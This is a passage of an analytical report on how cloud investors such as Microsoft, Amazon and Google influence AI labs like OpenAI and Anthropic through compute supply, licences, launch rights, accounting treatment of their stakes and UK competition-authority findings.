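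As a condition of the waivers, OpenAI had to use some of the new capacity primarily for training, according to the CMA, which did not publish the amount. Of the published terms, this one comes closest to letting an investor decide how a lab divides its computers. It applied to computers that Microsoft neither owned nor supplied, and it pushed OpenAI towards training. Microsoft presumably wanted the paying customers to stay on Azure, and it kept its exclusive right to host OpenAI's *API* (application programming interface), the service through which other companies' software uses the models.

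| | 2023 agreements | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where OpenAI can train | Azure only | Elsewhere if Microsoft declines to supply, or under a waiver | Any provider | Any provider |
| Where OpenAI can host its API | Azure only | Azure only | Azure, with exceptions | Any provider, but products launch first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive, with exceptions | Exclusive, with exceptions | Exclusive, extended to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |

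OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave Microsoft another chance to bargain. The CMA records that Microsoft held an investor protection relevant to the restructuring, but redacted what it was. OpenAI complained that Microsoft had an incentive to use the protection to gain influence over other matters, and the CMA thought the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. An ordinary-looking veto can give an investor a lot of bargaining power when the lab badly wants to do what the veto covers.

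In the end, Microsoft received its stake of about 27%, a large new Azure commitment and a longer licence. OpenAI no longer had to give Microsoft first refusal on its new computing business. OpenAI also announced that it could develop some products with other companies and serve them from any cloud, but any resulting API products would remain exclusive to Azure.

Microsoft's last exclusive rights ended in April 2026. According to the summary both companies published (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI can now serve all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft remains its "primary cloud partner". OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, but Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI. OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud before the change (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

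Microsoft used its exclusive right while it lasted. The CMA found that Microsoft's conduct as supplier had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. But the right became harder to defend as OpenAI grew. Enforcing it strictly during a shortage would have held back a lab that Microsoft partly owned, and Microsoft eventually settled for a larger order and a longer licence.

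### Delivering the machines, or cutting them off

A cloud company can pressure a lab through the timing of deliveries, even when it has promised the capacity. The CMA concluded from internal documents and OpenAI's evidence that Microsoft's control of computing allowed it to exert "significant pressure" on OpenAI. The CMA redacted most of the examples, including a passage on supply from an August 2023 Microsoft strategy paper. The public therefore knows that Microsoft's managers discussed supply, but not whether they ever withheld machines to pressure OpenAI.

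Investors also influence which chips a lab uses. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to make sure a major lab wasn't training only on a competitor's chips. Anthropic helps Amazon's chip designers develop future versions of Trainium, so it also influences Amazon's chips. Anthropic gets a chip better suited to its models, but its engineers spend time on code and designs they can't fully reuse elsewhere. The choice of chip affects a training run more than most contract terms do, because engineers adapt a model's design to the machines it will run on.

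Suspension would be far more drastic. AWS's standard customer agreement lets it suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if it decides that the customer's use poses a security risk or breaches the agreement, which includes an acceptable-use policy. Amazon cut off the social network Parler in January 2021 over posts that encouraged violence, and the site went offline. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians.

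Neither of those customers was an AI lab, and no cloud investor is publicly known to have suspended a lab in which it held shares. A large lab can negotiate its own terms, which may be narrower than the standard ones. If a suspension covered storage as well as chips, the lab could lose access to the saved copies of its model and be unable to resume the run elsewhere. The investor would also lose revenue and hurt the value of its own shares in the lab. A suspension without good grounds could be the kind of material breach that, as Sean reports, lets Anthropic end its Amazon contract.

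### Licences, and a limit on the investor's own training

A licence lets the investor use a model that the lab trained. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology let it build Copilot, its assistant, on OpenAI's models without training rival models. Until April 2026 that licence was exclusive, apart from OpenAI's own rights and some exceptions. One exception covered *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

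Other investors saw similar value in their partnerships. According to FTC staff, at least one cloud company viewed its deal as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive. Executives at one company agreed that it made no sense to pay for a partnership and also develop models at full scale themselves. Multiple partnerships gave the investor access to core technology such as the models, training methods or source code. By the arithmetic above, these must include at least one of Anthropic's partnerships. One cloud company could see its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

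Microsoft's licence apparently came with restrictions on Microsoft itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reportedly said in interviews in late 2025 that the earlier contract had stopped Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently and had limited the size of the models it could train, measured in FLOP. If so, the clearest known restriction on a training run in this partnership applied to the investor. Microsoft owned enough machines to train a very large model, but its contract with the lab it financed would not have allowed it.

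The October 2025 agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone has declared that AGI exists, its models are subject to compute thresholds. The companies did not publish the thresholds, but set them well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

The same agreement gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research until an expert panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first. Models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use count as research. Microsoft's rights to model weights, architecture and the code for running or fine-tuning models last longer. OpenAI can therefore expect Microsoft's rights to its internal models to expire before the rights to the models it sells.

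Microsoft could also influence whom OpenAI worked with. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product on OpenAI's API without OpenAI's help. When Apple approached OpenAI in the same period about putting ChatGPT features on its devices, Microsoft seems to have been content with a deal. The CMA withheld much of the reasoning in both cases, so it is hard to tell how often OpenAI gave up on a plan because it expected Microsoft to object.

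### Who gets a new model first

Some investors have the right to offer a new model as early as the lab does. FTC staff described one partnership with such a parity term, which also barred the lab from offering customers substantially better models through its own service. An internal document shows that one cloud company sought broader parity, covering features, price, sales commissions and marketing, but marked the timing of releases as the "core ask".

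OpenAI's current terms give Microsoft somewhat more than parity on launch timing. OpenAI's products launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support the necessary capabilities and chooses not to. Amazon also invested in OpenAI in 2026, so Microsoft's launch right can now put another cloud investor at a disadvantage.

Launch terms can affect a lab's work before the launch. To offer a model on the investor's platform on the first day, the lab has to hand over the model, or at least its technical requirements, in advance, so the investor learns that a run has succeeded before the public does. The lab also has a reason to design models that run well on the investor's machines, since weeks of adaptation would delay the release.

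Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release and could in principle have held up either company's release of a finished model. In June 2024 Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using the model in those tests, then confirmed that it had, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. *The Optimist* (2025), by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes another dispute, inside OpenAI, in which Altman reportedly told the company's directors that the safety board had approved several enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one.

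### What the investor can see

Every cloud company knows how many machines a customer uses, but one that invests in the customer can learn much more. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft required it to disclose certain technical information to Microsoft, and senior managers at the two companies met regularly. After Microsoft gave up its observer seat, a spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI.

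In the partnerships that FTC staff studied, at least one investor knew how many customers used the lab's own API, which a cloud supplier might not otherwise know. One investor saw weekly revenue trends. At least one partnership contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. One cloud company called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure needs, because a lab's plans for its next models show what kind of data centres and chips the industry will want.

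At least one partnership also let the companies exchange staff, who could join teams at the other company and spend most of their time there. One respondent called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. Another document described an interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner on faster inference, fine-tuning and support for model training.

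The investor's embedded engineers get closer to a training run than anyone else on its side. They may see the code, learn why a run failed and suggest changes. FTC staff published nothing to suggest that these engineers gave the lab orders. What they learn can still help the investor, especially in negotiations. If the cloud company knows when the lab plans its next large run and how many chips it needs, it also knows when the lab will be most anxious to sign a deal.

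Labs also benefit from these exchanges. Their engineers met regularly with the cloud company's staff to fix problems that were blocking their work. At least one lab also sought, or planned to seek, training data from the investor's products. Large cloud companies run search engines, office software and other services that hold data nobody can collect from the open web, so an investor may be able to offer a lab better training data as well as computing power.

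### Can an investor without votes still get its way?

One argument is that investors without votes have no say. OpenAI made this argument early in the CMA's investigation. It said that Microsoft could not even materially influence its policy, and that OpenAI alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research and training, safety work and products. In describing the partnership, the CMA also said that OpenAI chose its models and research.

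OpenAI also did things that Microsoft can't have welcomed. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft told the CMA directly targeted Microsoft's business customers. In 2024 it connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as to Microsoft's storage service, and it raised $6.6 billion in a round that brought in several outside investors. A company under Microsoft's orders would probably not have launched ChatGPT Enterprise or connected ChatGPT to Google Drive, and would have raised less from outside investors.

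In September 2024, OpenAI changed its account and told the CMA that Microsoft had potential levers over five critical inputs. It also gave examples of Microsoft using them. Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. OpenAI was looking for better terms and could gain from a regulator's sympathy, while Microsoft wanted to avoid a finding that it controlled OpenAI. The internal documents are better evidence than either company's submissions, and they support the view that OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's machines gave Microsoft influence, at least over commercial decisions.

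That influence is probably greatest over matters the existing contract does not settle. Suppose an investor has promised a lab 100,000 chips, and the lab then decides its next run needs 150,000. Withholding the promised chips would breach the contract, but the investor is free to delay offering the other 50,000 and to ask for something in return, such as a longer licence or earlier access to the finished model. Frontier labs have needed more machines almost every year, so they keep having to ask for more. This is roughly what happened to OpenAI, whose needs outgrew its 2023 agreements within about a year.

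An investor can delay a run this way, or make it smaller or more expensive. Making the lab leave out a dataset or add a safety test would be much harder. The investor could try to demand such a change in return for new capacity, but no published document shows one doing so. Investors seem to have used their leverage to get things that earn them money, mainly exclusivity, licences and access to customers.

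### What changes with several suppliers

Anthropic is in a stronger position than OpenAI was in 2023 because it buys from many companies. The minimum it has committed to spend with Google is about 14% of its $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments, with Amazon about 12% and Microsoft about 5%. These contracts run for different periods, so the percentages are only a rough guide to each company's share of capacity in a given year, but they suggest that Anthropic could lose any one of the three and keep most of its computing. Before 2025, OpenAI would have lost nearly all of its computing if Microsoft had stopped supplying it.

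Pooling protects Anthropic better than it protects a training run already under way. Anthropic can answer customers' questions on whichever chips are free, but a large training run generally needs thousands of closely networked chips, often of the same kind, so it depends on whoever operates them until it finishes. That operator could interrupt the run, but would know that Anthropic could place its next one with someone else.

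The suppliers also overlap. Broadcom helps design and produce Google's TPUs, so capacity that Anthropic leases from Broadcom may still depend on Google's technology. Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips through several clouds, and a shortage at Nvidia would affect all of them at once. In the prospectus, as quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

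Anthropic can't credibly threaten to move all its work away from Amazon, because it would still owe the minimum under its purchase commitment. But it can threaten to give its next expansion to Google, which Amazon would want to prevent. Both sides therefore have something to bargain with when Anthropic needs new capacity, and a lab with three large clouds competing for the order should get better terms than a lab with one.

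Anthropic can spread its computing across clouds more easily than its sales. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and their operators bill the customers and collect the money. Anthropic can move a training run to another cloud, but not a customer who buys everything through AWS. An investor that wanted to put pressure on Anthropic might therefore have more leverage through marketplace sales than through computing.

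Forlini reported that Anthropic also plans to have its own data centres, where no cloud company could switch off a run or put another customer first. Anthropic would still need chips for them, and AMD, Broadcom, Google and Nvidia, which all design AI chips, bought non-voting shares in Anthropic when it listed.

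## Who controls the lab according to the accounts?

No cloud investor reports that it controls a lab. Microsoft accounts for OpenAI as a company it can influence. Amazon accounts for Anthropic and OpenAI as companies whose securities it owns, and Alphabet appears to treat Anthropic the same way. The accounting treatment affects what an investor has to publish. Microsoft has to disclose its revenue from OpenAI, while Amazon mentions a commercial arrangement with Anthropic in its quarterly report but gives no revenue figure for it.

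### Control, influence or neither

Under US accounting rules, an investor that controls a company must *consolidate* it, which means adding all of the company's revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own, as if the two were one business.

An investor with more than half of a company's votes normally controls it. Votes are a poor guide, though, when the company can't finance itself without further support or when its shareholders lack the usual powers. Accounting rules call such a company a *variable interest entity*. An investor consolidates it if the investor has the power to direct the activities that most affect the company's economic performance and if the investor's share of the losses or benefits could be significant. Microsoft (2026) sets out this test in its annual report for the year to June and concludes that it doesn't have to consolidate any of its investments of this kind. Amazon,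 in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, came to the same conclusion about Anthropic and OpenAI.

Neither company explains its reasoning, but the benefits are plainly large. Microsoft has about 25% of OpenAI, and Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Both must therefore have decided that they lack the power to direct the activities that matter most to the lab's results. Those activities presumably include choosing which models to train and how to sell them, so this decision is the closest the accounts come to the question of who controls a training run.

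Amazon has no ordinary votes in Anthropic, which supports Amazon's conclusion. Anthropic considers itself a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because its founders hold a majority of the votes.

The accounting test for control depends on rights to make decisions. Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI through its supply of computers, but a supplier's bargaining power generally doesn't count as power to direct a customer's activities. Investors also have good reasons not to want control in the accounting sense. If Microsoft consolidated OpenAI, it would have to include all of OpenAI's losses in its accounts and cancel out its sales to OpenAI, which came to $24.1 billion in the year to June.

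An investor without control must next determine whether it has *significant influence* over the company's policies. Under the rules, it is presumed to have this if it holds 20% or more of the voting shares. Other signs include a board seat, large transactions between the two companies, exchanges of managers and technological dependence. An investor with significant influence normally uses the *equity method*, recording its share of the company's profit or loss as its own. If it owns 25% of a company that loses $4 billion, it records a loss of about $1 billion, even if the company's shares have doubled in price.

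Investors record most other shares at *fair value*, the price they would fetch in an orderly sale. If the shares have no market price, an investor can instead record them at cost and change the figure only when a similar share sells at a new price or the investment loses value. Convertible notes follow different rules because they are debt. Amazon records its notes at fair value but keeps the gains out of its profit until the notes convert.

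| Investor | Lab | Treatment | Effect on the investor's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Equity method | Share of OpenAI's losses, plus gains when OpenAI issues shares to others at a high price |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Apparently cost, adjusted to new prices | Gains when Anthropic's price rises |
| Amazon | Anthropic (notes) | Fair value | None until the notes convert |
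| Amazon | Anthropic and OpenAI (preferred shares) | Cost, adjusted to new prices | Gains when a funding round sets a higher price |
| Alphabet | Anthropic | Revalued along with other private companies | Gains when Anthropic's price rises |

Amazon's relationship with Anthropic shows at least two of the signs of influence, since the companies do a great deal of business with each other and work together on chip design. But the equity method applies only to ordinary shares and close equivalents, and in September Amazon held notes and preferred shares. An investor can therefore have real influence over a lab without having to use the equity method, depending on which securities it bought. Amazon now holds non-voting ordinary shares, so it may have to reconsider whether the method applies.

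The choice of accounting method makes similar stakes look very different. Microsoft recorded all its equity-method investments at a combined $12.0 billion in June 2026, so its stake in OpenAI can't have been recorded at more than that. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $852 billion, a 25% stake would be worth about $213 billion.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses isn't simply its ownership percentage either. At the end of each period, Microsoft calculates what it would receive if OpenAI closed and paid out its net assets at book value, and it records the change in that amount. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) gives a net loss of $3.09 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2025 and a net gain of $207 million a year later. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025) described how readers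 had inferred OpenAI's total loss from the earlier figure. Dividing $3.09 billion by Microsoft's stake of about 27% also gives roughly $11.5 billion, but this is only an estimate because Microsoft's share of a loss can differ from its share of the company.

### A billion dollars of credits, entry by entry

Suppose a cloud company gives a lab $1 billion of credits in return for non-voting shares worth $1 billion. The lab uses the credits evenly over two years. Serving them costs the cloud company $400 million, which it pays in cash as the credits are used. The cloud company has no significant influence over the lab, and the value of the shares doesn't change.

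The shares are a non-cash payment for cloud services. Under the US revenue standard, ASC 606, the cloud company measures them at fair value when the contract begins. It therefore records a $1 billion investment and $1 billion of *unearned revenue*, a liability for computing it still has to provide. The lab records $1 billion of new share capital and $1 billion of prepaid computing. Each year the lab uses half the credits, so the cloud company moves $500 million from unearned revenue to revenue, and the lab moves $500 million from prepaid computing to expenses.

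In the second version, the cloud company pays $1 billion in cash for the shares, and the lab promises to spend $1 billion on the company's cloud over the same two years. The promise doesn't appear on either balance sheet. Each company can describe it in the notes to its accounts, the lab as a commitment and the cloud company as future business.

| $ million | Cloud company, credits | Cloud company, cash | Lab, credits | Lab, cash |
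| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash on day one | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | +1,000 |
| Revenue each year | 500 | 500 | – | – |
| Computing cost each year | 200 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Profit each year from the deal | 300 | 300 | −500 | −500 |
| Cash each year | −200 | +300 | 0 | −500 |
| Total cash after two years | −400 | −400 | 0 | 0 |

In both versions, the cloud company reports a $600 million profit over two years, although it has paid out $400 million more cash than it has received and its only gain is the shares. If the lab then fails and the shares become worthless, the cloud company writes off $1 billion, and its overall loss is the $400 million it spent serving the credits.

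The two deals differ in when the cloud company's cash moves and how its accounts label it. With credits, its operations use $200 million of cash a year. With cash, they bring in $300 million a year, and the $1 billion it paid at the start appears separately as an investment. The cash deal therefore makes the cloud business look as if it has a customer that pays with its own money.

Overpaying for the shares shouldn't increase the cloud company's revenue. If the shares in the credit deal were worth only $800 million, its revenue over the two years would be $800 million. If it paid $1 billion in cash for the same shares, the extra $200 million would normally count as a payment to a customer, which reduces revenue by the same amount. This protection depends on valuing a private company's shares fairly and on the accountants assessing the investment and the cloud contract together, as the rules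 require when two contracts are negotiated as a package.

If the lab's value later doubles, the cloud company's revenue from the credits stays at $1 billion, and the increase counts as an investment gain.

An outsider would struggle to find either version in real accounts. Amazon had $25.0 billion of unearned revenue at the end of 2025, mostly from prepaid AWS services and Prime memberships, and a lab's credits would be included in that total. A purchase commitment would be part of the roughly $364 billion of future services, mainly from AWS, that Amazon had promised customers under long-term contracts as of March 2026.

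### Gains for Amazon, a loss for Anthropic

In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its investment in Anthropic. About $12.3 billion of it came from revaluing Amazon's preferred shares after Anthropic raised money at a higher price. The other $4.5 billion had built up on convertible notes and entered Amazon's profit when some of those notes converted to shares. The gains equaled about 42% of Amazon's pre-tax income for the quarter but brought in no cash.

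In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) reported another $53.4 billion of non-operating income, primarily from Anthropic. Anthropic held no new funding round between July and September, and Amazon adjusted the value of its Anthropic preferred shares by only $39 million. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) attributes the fall in Amazon's profit that quarter mainly to the $9.5 billion of gains from Anthropic included in the same quarter of 2025. AWS was growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years, so the fall in net income was a poor guide to how the cloud business was doing.

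Alphabet's profit rose for the same reason. Fortune (2026) attributed about $28.7 billion of Alphabet's $62.6 billion first-quarter profit to increases in the value of its stakes in private companies, primarily Anthropic. Microsoft, which has a much smaller stake in Anthropic, included a $3.2 billion gain on it in its results for the quarter to June (Microsoft, 2026).

Anthropic, by contrast, reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing the notes as Anthropic became more valuable, and that the company's cash flow for the period was positive, at $3.9 billion.

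A lab can record a loss because its shares have become more valuable. Suppose it owes an investor $100 on a note that converts into ten shares. When the shares are worth $20 each, the note is worth $200. If they rise to $50, the note is worth $500, and a lab that carries its notes at fair value has to record the extra $300 as a loss. The lab hasn't paid anything, and when the note converts, it will give the investor shares instead of money.

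Amazon's notes have a face value of $6.2 billion, but Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion at the end of September. Because the notes rose in value, Anthropic charged $94.3 billion against its results for the first nine months of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors writes that "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge", which is true of the notes but not normally of shares, because a company doesn't revalue its own equity. Amazon's $12.3 billion gain on preferred shares should therefore have no matching loss at Anthropic.

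The notes still outstanding after Anthropic's listing convert into about 1.5 billion shares. If Anthropic keeps valuing the notes the same way, every $1 rise in its share price will add roughly $1.5 billion to its reported losses.

Operating profit excludes these charges and is a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay for its next training run. Rijo reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing.

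### One set of notes, two values

Amazon valued the same notes at $146.2 billion on the same date, $15.7 billion more than Anthropic did. Because each note converts into a fixed number of shares, Cape Fear Advisors could work out the share price implied by each valuation, which is $79.44 for Amazon's and $70.91 for Anthropic's. Anthropic had filed a price range of $70 to $78 for its listing, which lies almost entirely between those two prices.

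Amazon also valued its preferred shares in Anthropic at only $56.40 per ordinary share, because it based that figure on Anthropic's last funding round, in May and June. Amazon took expected share offerings into account when it estimated the value of the notes.

Borrowers and lenders normally value the same debt somewhat differently, in part because its fair value to the borrower reflects the borrower's own creditworthiness. Cape Fear Advisors found no explanation for the size of this gap. The notes had no market price, so both companies had to estimate their value, and nothing suggests that either broke the rules. Still, the two estimates differ by billions of dollars, so a regulator could not tell from them how much Amazon had at stake in Anthropic.

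Amazon says its maximum loss on these investments is generally limited to their recorded value plus any money it has promised but not yet invested. That figure excludes the income Amazon would lose if Anthropic failed and stopped buying from AWS.

### Paying without cash

Zinner reports that Amazon has another way to recover the money it lent through the notes. If they mature without converting, Amazon can choose *set-off*, which means subtracting what Anthropic owes on the notes from what Amazon owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. For example, if Amazon held $2 billion of matured, unconverted notes and owed Anthropic $3 billion under those agreements, it could pay $1 billion and treat the notes as settled.

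If Anthropic ran short of money, set-off would let Amazon recover its loan without waiting with other creditors. It would also take money from Anthropic when Anthropic needed it most, perhaps in the middle of a training run. The amount is fairly small, however. The notes remaining after the conversions at the listing have a face value of about $5.2 billion, less than one month of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

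Amazon would also get far less from repayment than from conversion, because the notes convert at a small fraction of what the shares are worth. It can waive its ownership cap, so it would probably convert the notes before they matured unless Anthropic's shares had lost almost all their value.

Anthropic can also pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent by giving Broadcom notes instead of cash. It still records the expense of using the chips, but the unpaid rent becomes long-term debt, and no rent payment appears on its cash flow statement. At the normal interest rate Rijo found in the contract, a debt of the full $42 billion would grow by about $3.9 billion in a year.

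An estimate of Anthropic's computing based only on its cash payments would leave out the chips it had paid for with notes. A regulator should look at the expense and the new debt as well as the cash.

### What a regulator can learn

A lab's accounts are a good source on how much it depends on its investors. OpenAI has published no accounts, but Ed Zitron, a technology writer, reported figures from its audited 2025 statements, which the Financial Times verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors, which relayed the figures, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. That is more than OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion, so OpenAI could only pay Microsoft with money from investors or lenders.

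In June 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion for past sales, according to Microsoft's accounts. That is about three months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI. Microsoft publishes the figure because it accounts for OpenAI under the equity method, which makes OpenAI a related party.

Lease accounting can also help a regulator find machines. Under US accounting rules, a lab has a lease if it can direct how particular machines or buildings are used and gets nearly all the benefit from them. Once a long lease begins, the lab records it on its balance sheet. If the supplier can choose which machines serve the lab, the lab is buying a service, and future payments appear only in the notes. A lease therefore suggests that a lab directs identifiable equipment, as with Anthropic's 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a site in Hawesville, Kentucky.

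A regulator may still need several companies' filings to find out who owns the equipment. Cape Fear Advisors describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The details are spread across the filings of four other companies. Broadcom's filing refers only to "a customer", although a press release about the financing named Anthropic.

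Securities regulators can ask companies for more information. In May 2026, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its computing agreement with Anthropic as a material contract. But regulators are concerned with whether investors have the information they need, so they would have little reason to ask about one training run. The hypothetical $120 million run would equal 0.06% of Amazon's sales in the third quarter of 2026.

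Even a regulator who knew that cost could not work out the training compute without the prices that Anthropic redacted from its filed contracts. At $4 per chip-hour, $120 million buys 30 million chip-hours, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP with the chips and efficiency assumed earlier. At $1.50, it buys 80 million chip-hours, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The accounts do not identify the model either. A lab can report a successful run, a failed run and hundreds of small experiments together as research and development costs. The figures also arrive late. A 100-day run that began on 1 July 2026 would have ended in early October, three weeks before Amazon published its results for the quarter.

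Finally, the accounts don't show who approved a run. The consolidation test concerns who has the power to direct a company's main activities in general. An auditor would check this by reading the contracts and the rules for electing the board, and would not need to find out who authorised a particular run.

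## Do competition authorities think the cloud investor is in control?

No competition authority has publicly found that a cloud investor controls a lab. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority came closest in March 2025, when it found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial decisions but could not dictate them. It also found that Google did not have even the lowest level of influence over Anthropic that UK law recognises, and it never decided whether Amazon did.

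These findings come from merger law, which deals mainly with companies that buy other companies. An authority has to show that a deal counts as a merger before it can consider whether the deal harms competition. The CMA's reviews of the cloud companies' partnerships with Mistral, Anthropic and OpenAI all ended before it considered harm.

### The UK's three levels of control

The lowest level is *material influence*, where an investor can materially influence a company's policy but not control it, for example by vetoing some of the company's plans. The next is *de facto control*, where the investor can determine the company's policy without a majority of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, or full legal control, which normally requires more than half the votes.

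Suppose a lab wants to sell its models through a second cloud company. An investor with material influence might get the plan delayed or changed. An investor with de facto control could in practice decide which clouds sold the models. One with a controlling interest could also vote out directors who refused to go along with its decision.

The CMA says there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, and each covers a range of situations. It looks at both the contract and how the relationship works in practice. It considers votes, board seats, loans and supply agreements. It may also consider whether a company has become less willing to pursue certain plans because it expects the investor to object.

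The CMA can review a deal only if the investor has reached a new level of control. In 2024, it also required either that the lab's UK turnover exceed £70 million, a threshold that rose to £100 million in January 2025, or that the lab and the investor together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. Once the deal is complete and the important facts are known, the CMA has four months to act.

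### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA believes that Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI with its first investment, in July 2019, and Microsoft accepted this during the investigation. The CMA saw no reason to look into the deal at the time because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreements. The CMA decided that Microsoft's level of control had not changed, and again did not investigate.

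When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the CMA was years too late to review Microsoft's original influence over OpenAI. It could only review whether that influence had since increased to de facto control. Microsoft's part in Altman's return made this seem possible, and the CMA invited comments on 8 December.

The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the formal inquiry began on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day, so nearly all the work took place in the 15 months before it opened. The partnership changed a good deal in those months, and the CMA assessed it as it stood at the end.

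The CMA examined three ways in which Microsoft might control OpenAI:

| Possible source of control | Evidence of influence | Evidence of its limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment and governance | Microsoft was the largest investor, and its managers dealt regularly with OpenAI's | Few formal rights; new outside investors; a larger and mostly independent board |
| Supply of computing | Microsoft had long been the only supplier and could put OpenAI under pressure | From January 2025, OpenAI could buy some computing elsewhere |
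| Licence and commercial rights | Microsoft had an exclusive licence, and the agreements contained consent provisions | OpenAI developed models and pursued other business independently |

On investment, the CMA found cases in which Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy, but it redacted what they were about. OpenAI had since reduced its dependence on Microsoft's money by bringing in outside investors and arranging to borrow up to $4.4 billion from banks. Its non-profit's board grew from four members to ten between December 2023 and January 2025. The CMA concluded that in November 2023 Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver".

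The evidence on computing was stronger. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could use its supply of computing to exert a high degree of influence, even after giving up part of its exclusivity in January 2025.

The evidence on licences is the hardest to assess because the CMA withheld so much of it. The CMA redacted both companies' early account of certain consent provisions. It then wrote that their internal documents revealed "numerous instances" of something, which it also redacted. It published only fragments of three examples. In the last, OpenAI decided in the second half of 2024 not to pursue something that the CMA did not name.

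The CMA found that Microsoft used its influence to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial objectives, but could not determine those plans. It gave particular weight to OpenAI's falling reliance on Microsoft for computing. This suggests that the case would have been closer a year earlier, when Microsoft was still the exclusive supplier, although the CMA did not say it would have decided differently. Microsoft has since lost its remaining exclusive rights, so the case for de facto control is probably weaker now than in March 2025.

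The CMA had no power to review the partnership because Microsoft had not reached a new level of control. It said this was not a finding "that no competition concerns arise". It had been concerned that Microsoft might restrict access to OpenAI's models for rivals, particularly other cloud companies and makers of office software. It had also wanted to know how the partnership affected the market for renting AI chips, where OpenAI was a potentially important customer, but it never ruled on either issue.

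Some critics thought the decision showed that the CMA had been weakened, and Foxglove, a British campaign group, argued that large technology companies had persuaded the government to do this. The decision came only weeks after Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, became the CMA's interim chair. The timing looks bad, but the January 2025 changes to the contract could also explain the decision. The CMA also found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence, which it didn't need to do if it was eager to please the company. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the CMA redacted much of the evidence that would show how close Microsoft came to de facto control.

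### Mistral, Amazon and Google

The CMA had already turned down three similar cases in 2024, for different reasons:

| Partnership | Decision | Did the investor have material influence? | Was the lab big enough in the UK? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | No | Not decided |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | No, on both turnover and share of supply |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Not on turnover; share of supply not decided |
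| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019, but not de facto control | Not decided |

Mistral, a French lab, was the easiest case. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) describes a €15 million investment in bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the company. Microsoft had no board seat or special vetoes. Mistral had promised to use Azure, but it got most of its computing from other suppliers and could sell its models through other platforms.

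The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists features that could contribute to Amazon having material influence over Anthropic, including its supply of computing and its right to advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. But Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service for which the two companies together had 25% of the UK market. The CMA therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence, and its decision doesn't prove that Amazon had none.

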